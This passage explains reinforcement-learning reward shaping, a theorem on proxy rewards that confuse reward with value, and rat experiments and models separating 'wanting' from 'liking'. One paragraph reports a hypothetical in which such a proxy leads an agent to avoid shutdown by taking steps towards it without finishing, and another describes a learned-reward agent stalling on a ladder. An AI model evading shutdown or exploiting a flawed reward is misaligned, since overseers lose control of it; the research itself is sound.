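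Discounting can also turn a bonus for progress into a penalty. With γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from a state with potential 50 to one with potential 50.4 gets a shaping reward of 0.99 × 50.4 − 50 = −0.104. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by making the potential grow exponentially as the agent gets closer to the goal.

Some engineers want to reward particular actions as well as states, so they use a potential Φ(s, a). Shaping then lowers each action's value by a different amount, and the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before it compares its options. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found that a published method, which learned its potential from a human's advice during training, wrongly omitted this correction. The method's inventors had argued that the correction was unnecessary if the potential started at zero, but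 the potential changes as the agent learns, so the bias remains. When Behboudian and colleagues added the correction, good advice no longer sped up learning. They proposed instead to let the advice influence the agent's choices directly, with a weight that gradually falls to zero.

Bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states are even harder to make safe, because they depend on everything the agent has seen so far. One method is to let the agent collect them during a run and subtract them all at the end. The subtraction must offset discounting, so it grows with the delay. With γ at 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.1 after 1,000 steps requires a penalty of about 2,300. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested this method and two related ones on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. None of them did better than an ordinary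 novelty bonus with no safety guarantee.

Their own method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions are best. It separately estimates the value of the task's own rewards and the value of the bonuses. In the checkpoint example, it would keep the bonus of 0.1 and add a penalty of just over 0.079 for stepping back, the smallest penalty that makes going straight to the goal the best policy. The agent still collects the bonus on its way to the goal, so its return is 1.09 instead of 0.99. Forbes and colleagues report that ADOPS outperformed the ordinary novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. The exact version of the rule uses the true optimal values, but an agent in training has only estimates of them.

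*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods whose extra rewards change during training. The classical guarantee covers a fixed potential, but modern systems also reuse old experience and rescale rewards during training. Researchers still don't know how fast a shaping reward can change without destabilising the learner.

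### When value is mistaken for reward

Engineers add shaping rewards deliberately, but a reward function can also contain the same kind of bonus by mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies such reward functions. A person who wants an agent to reach a goal may also approve of states close to the goal. Counting this approval as reward confuses a state's reward with its value.

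Let r be the true reward for each state and V* its relative value, which is how much more than the long-run average the agent can expect to earn from there if it behaves optimally. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some positive constant c, some constant k and some β between 0 and 1, but above 0. The number β is the degree of conflation. (It has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty.) The constants c and k allow for harmless changes of scale and offset.

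Marklund and colleagues then construct an environment with three states. In the common state, which earns 0, the agent can try to move on, but succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. Success takes it to the instrumental state, which earns −1. There it can stay, or move to the terminal goal, which earns a large reward M. From the goal it returns to the common state. (The goal is terminal in the sense of being wanted for its own sake, and does not end the run.)

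Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, so the best policy averages 0.97 per step. The worst policy stays in the instrumental state and averages −1. The table shows how a conflation of 3 per cent changes the rewards when the value of the common state is set to zero.

| State | True reward | Relative value | Proxy reward at β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
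| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

An agent that maximises the proxy stays in the instrumental state for ever and gets the worst possible true result. Staying there gives a proxy reward of 1.94 at every step, while a full round averages only about 1 per step. This happens even though the proxy looks almost right and still rewards the goal about fifty times as much as the instrumental state. With these values of M and ε, any conflation above about 2 per cent is enough to cause it.

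The general theorem is that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the optimal policy for the proxy averages −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β², but the example shows that these bounds are stricter than necessary. Both conditions matter. If ε were 0.5, so that the agent could return to the goal quickly, trapping the agent would take a conflation of about 58 per cent.

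The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. With the same proxy rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the instrumental state would be worth about 19 and moving on would be worth at least 92, so the agent would go to the goal. As with the checkpoint, the agent prefers a small reward to a large one only if it can collect the small one often and gives enough weight to the distant future.

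Using V* as a potential would have been harmless. Without discounting, an agent that stayed in the instrumental state would get a shaping reward of V* − V* = 0 at each step. The harm comes from rewarding the agent for being in a promising state instead of for getting closer to the goal.

Marklund and colleagues also show how this mistake can arise when a program learns rewards from people's choices. A common method shows a person two short stretches of behaviour and assumes that they choose according to the rewards within each stretch. Suppose the person also considers how promising the final state is. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation of reward and value. In the three-state environment with ε at 0.01, this learned reward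 leads to the worst policy when M is above about 1.01. With longer stretches, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

There is some evidence of this outside the three-state example. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent played Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from people. It had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top rung. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy explains this as conflation, since the top of the ladder is valuable only as a way to reach the key. Marklund and colleagues are more cautious about the game Private Eye, in which an agent moved left and right below a suspect's window. They think the learned reward may partly have come from almost catching the suspect, which is a different error.

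Marklund and colleagues also suggest that conflation could make an agent avoid being switched off. If people want it to shut down and the proxy gives reward for steps towards shutdown, the agent may keep taking such steps without finishing. This example is hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state environment. They expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value, so their definition is probably too narrow for practical use. For more complex environments, they identify two warning signs: high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and valuable states with below-average reward that it can visit as often as it chooses.

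## Animal experiments that separate "wanting" from "liking"

An artificial agent's reward is a number that an engineer can look up, but psychologists have to infer how much a rat values sugar from its behaviour. They traditionally measured how much sugar the rat ate, how hard it worked for the sugar, or whether it chose sugar over something else, and so treated pursuit as a measure of pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argue that one can change without the other because different brain processes produce them.

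The process behind pursuit is called "wanting", or incentive salience, and the one behind pleasure is called "liking". The quotation marks signal that neither process has to be conscious. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy faces too briefly to notice them. They then poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and were willing to pay more for it, than people who saw neutral faces, but their ratings of their own mood did not change.

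### How researchers measure each one

Researchers measure "liking" by infusing a fluid into a rat's mouth through a thin tube. Berridge and Robinson used 1 ml over a minute. A mirror under the transparent floor reflects the rat's face into a video camera, and the researchers count the rat's reactions by playing the video in slow motion. Sugar mostly produces tongue protrusions and paw licks, while bitter quinine produces gapes, chin rubs and flailing forelimbs. Newborn babies make related faces at sweet and bitter tastes. The fluid arrives whatever the rat does, so the test works even in a rat that refuses to eat.

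A rat still licks and gapes at tastes after surgeons have disconnected its brainstem from its forebrain, so these reactions could be reflexes. But an intact rat learns to gape at a taste that has made it ill, and a rat with the disconnection does not. A change in the reactions after learning is therefore a sign that the forebrain is evaluating the taste.

An animal shows "wanting" by what it does to get a reward, such as approaching it, choosing it, pressing a bar for it or starting to eat. It also shows "wanting" by how it responds to a cue that a reward is coming. When a lever slides into the cage shortly before food arrives, many rats approach the lever and nibble it, although the food would come anyway.

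### Rats without dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release in several regions, including the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. Rats that lose nearly all their dopamine ignore food and starve unless someone feeds them. The neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed that dopamine produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs, though he later withdrew the idea. If he had been right, these rats would be starving because food no longer tasted good.

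Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons, and ten control rats with the same fluid without the toxin. Two of the 28 died and four soon began to eat again. Twelve refused all food throughout the first series of tests, and the researchers kept them alive by tube feeding. On average, these twelve had lost 90 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74 per cent in the accumbens. Eight of them had lost over 98 per cent in the neostriatum, and three of those eight had lost over 99 per cent in both regions.

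The twelve animals reacted to sugar solution with as many licks and tongue protrusions as the controls, and both groups reacted more to a stronger solution. The eight with the heaviest losses in the neostriatum averaged 5.9 positive reactions, compared with 3.3 for the controls. Every group showed the same disgust at quinine.

The researchers then gave eight depleted rats and seven controls a new sweet taste, followed each time by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three pairings, both groups had switched from mostly positive reactions to disgust, so the depleted rats' reactions were more than reflexes. In a last experiment, diazepam, a sedative that also makes food more palatable to normal rats, increased positive reactions to sugar in both depleted and control rats.

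The evidence is weakest for the three rats with almost no dopamine. Diazepam raised their positive reactions from 4.65 to 14.3, but with only three animals the increase was not statistically significant. One of them reacted as positively as before to the taste that had made it ill, although all three showed more disgust. Even so, no group showed the clear fall in positive reactions to sugar that the pleasure hypothesis predicts. Paralysis probably does not explain the refusal to eat, since rats with similar damage groom themselves with at least as many paw strokes and licks as healthy rats.

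Drugs that block dopamine receptors also reduce the pursuit of rewards without making tastes less pleasant. Some studies suggested that one such drug, pimozide, gradually reduced "liking", but the laboratories involved re-examined the question together and could not reproduce the crucial evidence. Results in people are similar. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give normal pleasantness ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about rewards.

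### More pursuit without more "liking"

If dopamine drives "wanting" alone, raising it should increase pursuit and leave taste reactions unchanged. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a 2015 review, reports that rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards, eat more and work harder for food, but that experiments have not found a reliable increase in "liking".

Berridge and the psychologist Elliot Valenstein found that rats ate avidly while an electric current stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Yet the current did not increase their positive reactions to tastes and, if anything, increased their signs of disgust. It activates many brain systems besides dopamine, so this result alone could not identify which system made the rats eat.

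The taste test can detect an increase in "liking". Morphine in the nucleus accumbens makes rats eat more and increases their positive reactions. Berridge (2009), in *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards*, describes "hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre, in the accumbens and the nearby ventral pallidum, where opioids amplify the pleasure of tastes.

In the most extreme case, rats pursued something painful. Researchers used light to stimulate neurons in the amygdala whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but the stimulated rats kept returning to touch it and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine. Pairing it with cocaine reversed this preference. The stimulation changed which reward the rats pursued, even though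 the sugar and cocaine themselves were the same.

### A disgusting cue that becomes attractive

Researchers can change a rat's drive for salt by altering the state of its body instead of interfering directly with its brain. Very salty water normally disgusts rats, but they find it delicious when they are short of sodium. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) points out that laboratory rats almost never run short, because their food contains plenty. Researchers can therefore put a rat into a state of need it has never experienced.

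In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught about a dozen rats to associate one lever and a sound with an infusion of salt solution three times as strong as seawater, a lever in the opposite wall with sugar solution, and a third lever with nothing. (This is Mike Robinson; Terry Robinson co-wrote the dopamine study and the review of addiction.) After at least fifty pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

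One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt. The next day they presented the levers without any fluid, so the rats could not find out that salt now tasted good. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and began sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever hardly changed, and they still ignored the third lever.

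The researchers infused the salt solution again only afterwards. Positive taste reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, but tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive than it already was. In a later test, after the rats' sodium levels had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its appeal, although the rats had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

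This is hard to explain with the ordinary temporal-difference learner described earlier, which stores one value estimate for each cue. Fifty unpleasant experiences would have made the salt lever's estimate negative, and the estimate would rise only after the rat had tasted salt in its new state. The learner would therefore have avoided the lever on the first trial and approached it more over later trials.

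The salt experiment doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking" as cleanly as the dopamine experiments do. Over 80 per cent of the rats also made positive taste reactions to the salt lever towards the end of its presentations, so both "wanting" and "liking" had changed. The experiment instead showed that the rats' present attraction to the cue could differ from their past experience of what it predicted.

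Brain recordings show a similar switch. In *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009) studied how the brain's reward circuits respond to a salt cue when the body's needs change. Pathways in the ventral pallidum fired at a cue for sugar but not at a cue for intense salt, as Bownds (2009) explains in *"Wanting" what was never "liked"*. When the rats encountered the salt cue while sodium-depleted for the first time, it too could suddenly activate these pathways.

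Mike Robinson and Berridge also looked for Fos, a protein that neurons produce after a burst of activity, in separate groups of rats. The salt lever and sodium depletion together raised Fos by 1,700 per cent in one part of the nucleus accumbens and over 450 per cent in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. Depletion without the lever had smaller effects in fewer regions. The groups were small, and Fos shows only that neurons were active, not that they caused the behaviour.

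*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) gives a reason for caution on that last point. In rats with normal sodium levels, tasting salt lowered the activity of dopamine neurons below baseline. After sodium depletion, salt produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens did not reduce the rats' appetite for salt. Dopamine neurons can therefore respond to a change in what an animal needs without causing it to drink. But the experiment measured drinking, and dopamine may still affect how attractive a cue is.

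### Incentive sensitisation in addiction

Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction in 1993. Repeated, intermittent use of a drug such as cocaine makes the dopamine system of some users respond more strongly to the drug and its cues, and this sensitisation can last for years after they stop. If dopamine produces "wanting" but not "liking", cues will trigger stronger and stronger urges while the pleasure of the drug stays the same or declines. The theory doesn't require pleasure to decline, though it is commonly misread that way. Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed pleasure falling.

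A study that followed drinkers for ten years fits the theory well. Those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

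Parkinson's medication provides evidence closer to an experiment. People with untreated Parkinson's are less likely than others to develop addictions, but up to 45 per cent of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may have strong new urges, which in some cases lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients also take far more than the prescribed dose of L-dopa, a medicine that the brain turns into dopamine. In these patients, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released correlated with how much they wanted the drug but not with how much they liked it.

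Much of the other human evidence is correlational. For example, heroin users whose attention is more easily caught by heroin cues are more likely to relapse within three months, but both could result from heavier use. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*, a 2012 review, describes studies that estimated unconscious "wanting" from how quickly people chose between foods. People prone to binge eating showed more "wanting" for sweet, fatty foods, but such comparisons cannot show whether the "wanting" came before the overeating or resulted from it.

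Brain scans of addicted people have also produced conflicting results. Some show a weakened dopamine system, with fewer dopamine receptors of one type. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may have caused the loss, and that a laboratory with no sign of drugs may suppress a sensitised response. The second reply could be used to explain away almost any negative result, but it has some direct support. Cocaine users showed heightened dopamine responses when they could prepare the drug with their usual equipment, but not when the equipment was missing.

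Other theories of addiction emphasise relief from withdrawal, or habit. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to relieve withdrawal, but point out that relapse often happens long after withdrawal ends. They also argue against the habit theory, because people with addictions keep finding new ways to get money and drugs, which a fixed routine would not allow. They acknowledge that many drug users never become sensitised and only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted. Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory, but the evidence that wanting can grow without liking is fairly strong. It is less certain that sensitised dopamine is the main cause of addiction.

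### Other explanations of the experiments

Many researchers think dopamine is mainly a learning signal. When a monkey first receives a tasty liquid, its dopamine neurons fire on delivery. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the liquid, they fire at the light instead. The prediction error in temporal-difference learning should behave the same way. Berridge and Robinson point out that the neurons would also be expected to fire at the light if it had become attractive.

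A rat without dopamine might ignore food because it cannot learn what food is worth. The depleted rats did learn to dislike a taste that made them ill, but nobody tested whether they could learn to like a new one. *Dopamine in the Brain*, a 2015 review, describes an experiment that comes closer to testing this. Mice with no dopamine received caffeine, which made them active enough to explore a maze with food in it. When L-dopa restored their dopamine on a later day, their behaviour showed that they had learned where the food was. Animals can therefore learn about at least some rewards without dopamine, though dopamine may still contribute to learning in a normal brain.

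Dopamine might also affect how hard an animal will work for a reward, without making the reward more attractive. *Putting desire on a budget*, a 2012 review, cites experiments by the neuroscientist John Salamone and colleagues. When food was freely available, changing dopamine did not change which food rats preferred. When the preferred food required work, more dopamine made them work harder for it. The effort account fits many of the results on pursuit, but the dopamine-depleted rats ignored even food directly in front of them, which took little effort to eat. The two accounts are hard to separate by behaviour alone, since greater attraction and lower sensitivity to effort both make an animal work harder for a reward.

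A different rival explanation for the salt experiment is that the rat might have an internal model of what follows each lever. The rat would have stayed away if the model predicted only something disgusting, but the lever could become attractive at once if the model predicted a salty taste and the brain judged that taste by the body's current need for sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) takes a related approach by giving a reinforcement learning agent a measure of how far its body is from balance.

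The rats gnawed the lever, which is hard to explain if they were planning. The salt had always arrived automatically, so a rat with an accurate model would have had no reason to bite the lever. But the rats could still have used a model that predicted the taste and thereby made the lever attractive. The incentive-salience account already combines learning with bodily need, an idea that *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that a cue's motivational pull depends on the animal's internal state.

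### Why artificial agents need separate evidence

The evidence that "wanting" and "liking" are separate processes in rats comes from interventions in the brain. Removing dopamine stops rats from pursuing rewards but leaves their taste reactions intact, while opioids in small regions of the brain increase those reactions. An artificial agent may have nothing that corresponds to a taste reaction. Once trained, it can act without receiving any reward.

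Some agents have separate components for estimating values and choosing actions. Disabling the action-choosing component would stop the agent's behaviour while leaving its value estimates intact, which looks a little like the result in dopamine-depleted rats. But a value estimate is a prediction of future reward, whereas "liking" is a reaction to a reward that has arrived.

Behaviour that resembles the salt experiment would not be enough either. A single value function that takes battery charge as an input could make the delivery robot head for a charging point only when its battery is low, if the robot had trained with both full and low batteries. The rats, however, changed their behaviour in a state they had never been in before. A robot trained only on a full battery could not be relied on to do the same unless its designer had built in a rule for how the value of charging depends on need.

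## Models of "wanting", need and speed of response

The rats in the salt experiment approached a lever they had always avoided, although the solution it predicted had not changed. A mathematical model of "wanting" therefore needs to let the state of the body change how strongly a reward of fixed size attracts the animal.

### "Wanting" as learned value

The simplest proposal leaves need out. McClure, Daw and Montague (2003), in *A computational substrate for incentive salience*, equated incentive salience with the return that an animal has learned to expect, which is the value V of temporal-difference learning. In their model, dopamine carries the prediction error

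δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This error corrects V, and it also affects what the animal does at that moment. The animal considers one possible move at a time and accepts it with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−k(δ − b)])

where δ is the error that the move would produce, k sets how sharply the choice depends on it, and b is the effect of a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. An animal that rejects a move has to consider another one at the next moment, so a lower P means slower progress. With k at 4 and δ at 0.2, for example, raising b from 0 to 1 lowers the probability of accepting the move from 69 to 4 per cent.

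This fits an experiment by Ikemoto and Panksepp, who trained rats to run down a single-arm maze to a bottle of sugar solution. Blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens made the rats run much more slowly, but they drank a normal amount in 30 seconds when the researchers moved them to the bottle.

The model also explains a slower effect. Wise and colleagues gave rats low doses of the dopamine blocker pimozide in a similar maze. The rats ran normally at first but slowed over a second day of testing a week later, much like rats that no longer found food at the goal. McClure and colleagues subtract b from the error δ during learning too. Once a rat fully expects the food, δ at the goal is zero, so δ − b is negative and each trip lowers the goal's value, as a missing reward would.

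But V changes only with experience, so the model cannot explain why the rats approached the salt lever before they had tasted salt in their new state. A change in pursuit at the first encounter with a cue would refute the model as a complete account of "wanting", although its explanation of the gradual slowing could still be right.

### A factor for the state of the body

Jun Zhang, Berridge and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. They keep the learned values as they are and recalculate the motivational value Ṽ each time the animal meets the cue:

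Ṽ(s) = r̃(r, κ) + γV(s′)

The factor κ (kappa) is a positive number that represents the current state of the body or brain. It is 1 if the state is the same as during learning, above 1 for a stronger appetite and below 1 for a weaker one. It changes only the reward term r̃, in one of two ways:

- multiplying: r̃ = κr
- adding: r̃ = r + log κ

Suppose a rat has learned a value of −1 for the salt lever and sodium depletion raises κ to 5. Multiplying the value by κ gives −5, so the rat should avoid the lever more than before. Adding ln κ (1.61) to the value instead gives +0.61, so the rat should approach the lever.

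| κ | Learned value 1, multiplying | Learned value 1, adding | Learned value −1, multiplying | Learned value −1, adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.61 | −0.2 | −2.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.61 | −5 | 0.61 |

Zhang and colleagues use multiplication when a reward becomes more or less attractive and addition when it changes from bad to good or the reverse. Multiplying by a negative κ would also turn bad into good, but it would reverse the order of similar rewards. If three strengths of salt solution were worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting one the best. Adding 3.4, which corresponds to a κ of about 30, makes all three attractive and preserves their order.

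Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change an optimal agent's choices. κ can change choices because each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of sodium changes how attractive the salt lever is without affecting the sugar lever.

An experiment with two cues in a row supports the multiplying version. Rats heard a sound that signalled a second sound, which came just before sugar. With γ at 0.9 and a sugar reward of 1 counted at the second cue, the first cue is worth 0.9 and the second is worth 1. Raising κ to 3 raises the second cue's value to 3 but leaves the first at 0.9, because κ does not apply to the value of what comes next.

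In untreated rats, neurons in the ventral pallidum responded most to the earlier cue, as they would if they signalled prediction errors. A dose of amphetamine, which raises dopamine, shifted their firing towards the later cue. A course of heavy doses that had ended a month before did the same, and the two together had a larger effect. The shift appeared on the first presentations, and the neurons' response to the sugar itself did not change. Interpreting the shift as increased "wanting" depends on the assumption that "wanting" peaks at the later cue, although the rats did poke their noses into the sugar dish more often during that cue.

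Amphetamine injected into the accumbens also made rats press harder on a lever that had once earned sugar, but only during a sugar cue, which lasted about 30 seconds at a time. Zhang and colleagues regard this as evidence against planning, because a rat that had worked out that sugar was now worth more would have no obvious reason to change its mind when the cue stopped. Planning could still explain the result if the rat thinks of sugar only when something reminds it.

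The κ model would face strong counter-evidence if a new appetite usually left the relevant cue's pull unchanged until the animal had tasted the reward again, or if the appetite strengthened unrelated cues as much as the relevant one. Finer predictions are harder to test because nobody can measure κ separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and a researcher may not know whether to treat κ's effect as multiplicative or additive until the animal's behaviour has already changed. The model also has no learning rule of its own, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a step towards a better model.

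### Several attributes instead of two equations

Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, argue that multiplication is enough if a reward has more than one attribute. Salt water meets a need for sodium, but very salty water also threatens to leave the body with too much salt. Each attribute has its own multiplier, and the results add up:

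r̃ = κ_Na r_Na + κ_h r_h

Na stands for sodium and h for the danger of too much salt. In the example, a moderate solution scores 0.5 for sodium and 0 for danger, while a strong one scores 1 and −1. The multiplier for danger stays at 2.

| Need for sodium (κ_Na) | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much salt already) | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 |

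The strong solution becomes attractive once the need for sodium exceeds 2, without any switch between equations. A cue for sugar keeps the same value throughout, because sugar has its own attribute and multiplier. The bottom row, which extends their example, shows the model's weakness, which is that it predicts the rat will prefer the strong solution to the moderate one above a need of 4. Smith and Read accept that their model has such a reversal and say that it does not appear in the data, but they suggest that no living animal could reach the required level of need.

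In another version, they evaluate the good and bad attributes in separate brain systems and give the bad ones extra weight. All the multipliers can then be positive, but with their numbers the preference still reverses, at a need of 3.6. An experimenter could test both versions by offering rats a choice of solutions at increasing levels of depletion. The lever experiment cannot test them because it used only one strength of salt.

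The model also requires the rat to remember what the solution was like and evaluate that memory in its new state. Smith and Read call this simulated retasting, and there is evidence that rats cannot always do it. Dickinson and Balleine found that rats that had acquired an aversion to sugar water kept pressing a lever for it until they had a chance to taste it again. Approaching a cue and pressing a lever for a result may depend on different brain systems, in which case both findings could be right.

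### Reward as a return to balance

The models so far begin with a reward of fixed size and then adjust it. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, instead calculates the reward from the body's needs. As van Swieten and Bogacz (2020) explain in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, the theory describes the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity that the animal regulates. The distance from that point to the desired state, or set point, is what Keramati and Gutkin call drive. (It is an internal quantity, so it is not the same as drive in the sense of observed strength of pursuit.)

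The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the distance. If the distance measure is the square of the deficit d, an amount of food x gives a reward of

d² − (d − x)² = 2dx − x²

If reward is the reduction in squared distance from the set point, two units of food give a reward of 10² − 8² = 36 at a deficit of 10 and 2² − 0² = 4 at a deficit of 2. At no deficit, the reward is 0² − 2² = −4 because the animal overshoots the set point.

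| Deficit before eating | Reward for two units, squared distance | Reward for two units, plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −4 | −2 |

Squaring the distance makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal. With plain distance, two units of food are equally rewarding at every deficit of 2 or more. The reward in both columns changes sign at a deficit of 1, where the meal is twice what the animal needs.

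The choice of measure also determines whether needs interact. Suppose an animal has a food deficit of 10 and a water deficit of 10. If the model adds the squares of the two deficits, two units of food are worth 36, the same as if the animal were not thirsty. If it uses the straight-line distance, which is the square root of that sum, they are worth √200 − √164 = 1.34, compared with 2 for an animal that is hungry but not thirsty. An experiment on how thirst affects animals' effort for food could therefore provide evidence against one measure without refuting the theory.

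An agent with this kind of reward cannot profit by making itself hungry in order to eat. If D is the distance at each step, the return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting distance D₀ is fixed, so maximising the return means keeping later distances small. This reward closely resembles potential-based shaping with a potential of −D, but shaping would discount the later distance, making the first step's reward D₀ − γD₁. Every term in the return except D₀ would then cancel, and without another reward the agent would have no reason to eat.

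The theory fits the general finding that animals seek salt when they are short of it and reject it when they are not. But on its own it does not explain the first approach to the salt lever, because an agent that only stored its past homeostatic rewards would still assign the lever a negative value.

Evidence that food becomes more rewarding as an animal approaches its set point would count strongly against the squared version. Van Swieten and Bogacz point out that some things may have no set point, since economists usually assume that people always prefer more money. Squirrels that bury nuts also pursue food they do not intend to eat yet. The theory also assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the gauge that measures its deficit.

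### A possible circuit in the brain

Van Swieten and Bogacz suggest how a brain might calculate such a reward. They define the desirability of a state as minus half the squared distance from the set point, so the utility of an outcome of size r at a deficit of m is

U = mr − r²/2

This is half the squared-distance reward above. The benefit, mr, grows with need, but the penalty for overshooting, r²/2, is the same at every level of need.

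The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, have two main pathways. Activity in the Go pathway promotes an action and activity in the Nogo pathway suppresses it. Dopamine strengthens Go and weakens Nogo. In the model, the Go connections learn a strength G = r and the Nogo connections learn N = r²/2. If D now stands for the level of dopamine, between 0 and 1, the output is

T = DG − (1 − D)N

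Setting D = m/(1 + m) makes T equal to (1 − D)U. All the actions available at one moment share the same factor 1 − D, so the action with the highest utility U also has the highest output T. For two units of food, T is 1.64 at a deficit of 10, 0.67 at a deficit of 2 and −2 at no deficit, while U is 18, 2 and −2. The output stays within limits that real neurons could manage, but it greatly understates how much more useful food is to a starving animal than to a slightly hungry one.

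The model's main support comes from dopamine recordings by Cone and colleagues in rats that received salt after a cue. If the rats were short of sodium in both training and testing, their dopamine neurons responded to the cue. If they were short of sodium only in testing, the neurons responded to the salt but not the cue. If they had normal sodium levels in testing, the neurons responded to neither, regardless of sodium levels in training. An ordinary prediction error depends only on the reward and the learned estimate, so it would be the same in all four groups.

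Van Swieten and Bogacz first reproduce this pattern with a simplified version of the model that leaves out the penalty for overshooting. The prediction error is m(r − V), and the learning rule they derive multiplies it by m again, so the speed of learning depends on m². They set m at 2 for depleted rats and 0.2 for rats near balance, so the depleted rats learn 100 times as fast, and the rats near balance learn almost nothing about the cue.

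They also argue that the recordings contradict the adding version of the κ model. If rats in balance learn a value of −1 for the cue, a κ of 3 should raise it to about 0.1 when they become depleted, yet the dopamine response to the cue stayed near its baseline. The objection is fair if dopamine neurons signal the cue's motivational value. But the evidence for κ came partly from the ventral pallidum, where neurons responded to a salt cue the first time rats encountered it while depleted.

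The full model can reproduce an experiment in which rats trained in salt balance drank more of a salt-associated fluid once they were depleted. This result seems to depend on the initial strengths of the connections, G and N. With a reward of 0.5 and training at a deficit of 0.2, if both start at 0.1, as they do in other simulations by van Swieten and Bogacz, the estimated utility at a deficit of 2 is about 0.17, which is positive but below the true value of 0.875. If both start at zero, the estimate remains negative and the rat should continue to avoid salt.

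Another result is easier to explain with the model. Aw and colleagues trained fish to find food in one arm of a Y-shaped maze when hungry and in the other arm when nearly full. In later tests, the fish preferred the arm where they had fed while hungry, whether or not they were hungry then. In the simulation, a meal of 0.2 had a utility of 0.38 in the hungry state and 0.02 in the nearly full state, so meals of the same size produced stronger Go connections, and therefore more drive, for the arm associated with hunger.

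The circuit model makes three testable predictions. Hunger should increase the response of Go neurons and reduce that of Nogo neurons while an animal decides whether to eat. If animals have experienced each reward at many levels of hunger, Go activity should be proportional to reward size, and Nogo activity to its square. A drug that suppresses Nogo neurons should make animals more willing to eat large portions, especially when they are nearly full.

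### Networks that take need as an input

An engineer can make an artificial agent respond to need more directly, by giving the level of need to a neural network as an extra input. The network then estimates Q(s, a, m), the value of action a in state s at need m. If the reward for a resource is m times the amount x, the usual learning rule moves the estimate towards

mx + γ max Q(s′, a′, m′)

where s′ and m′ are the next state and the next level of need. After training at many levels of need, the network can change its choice as soon as the input changes, without any further learning. Unlike κ, which alters only the immediate reward term, the input can affect the value of a whole route.

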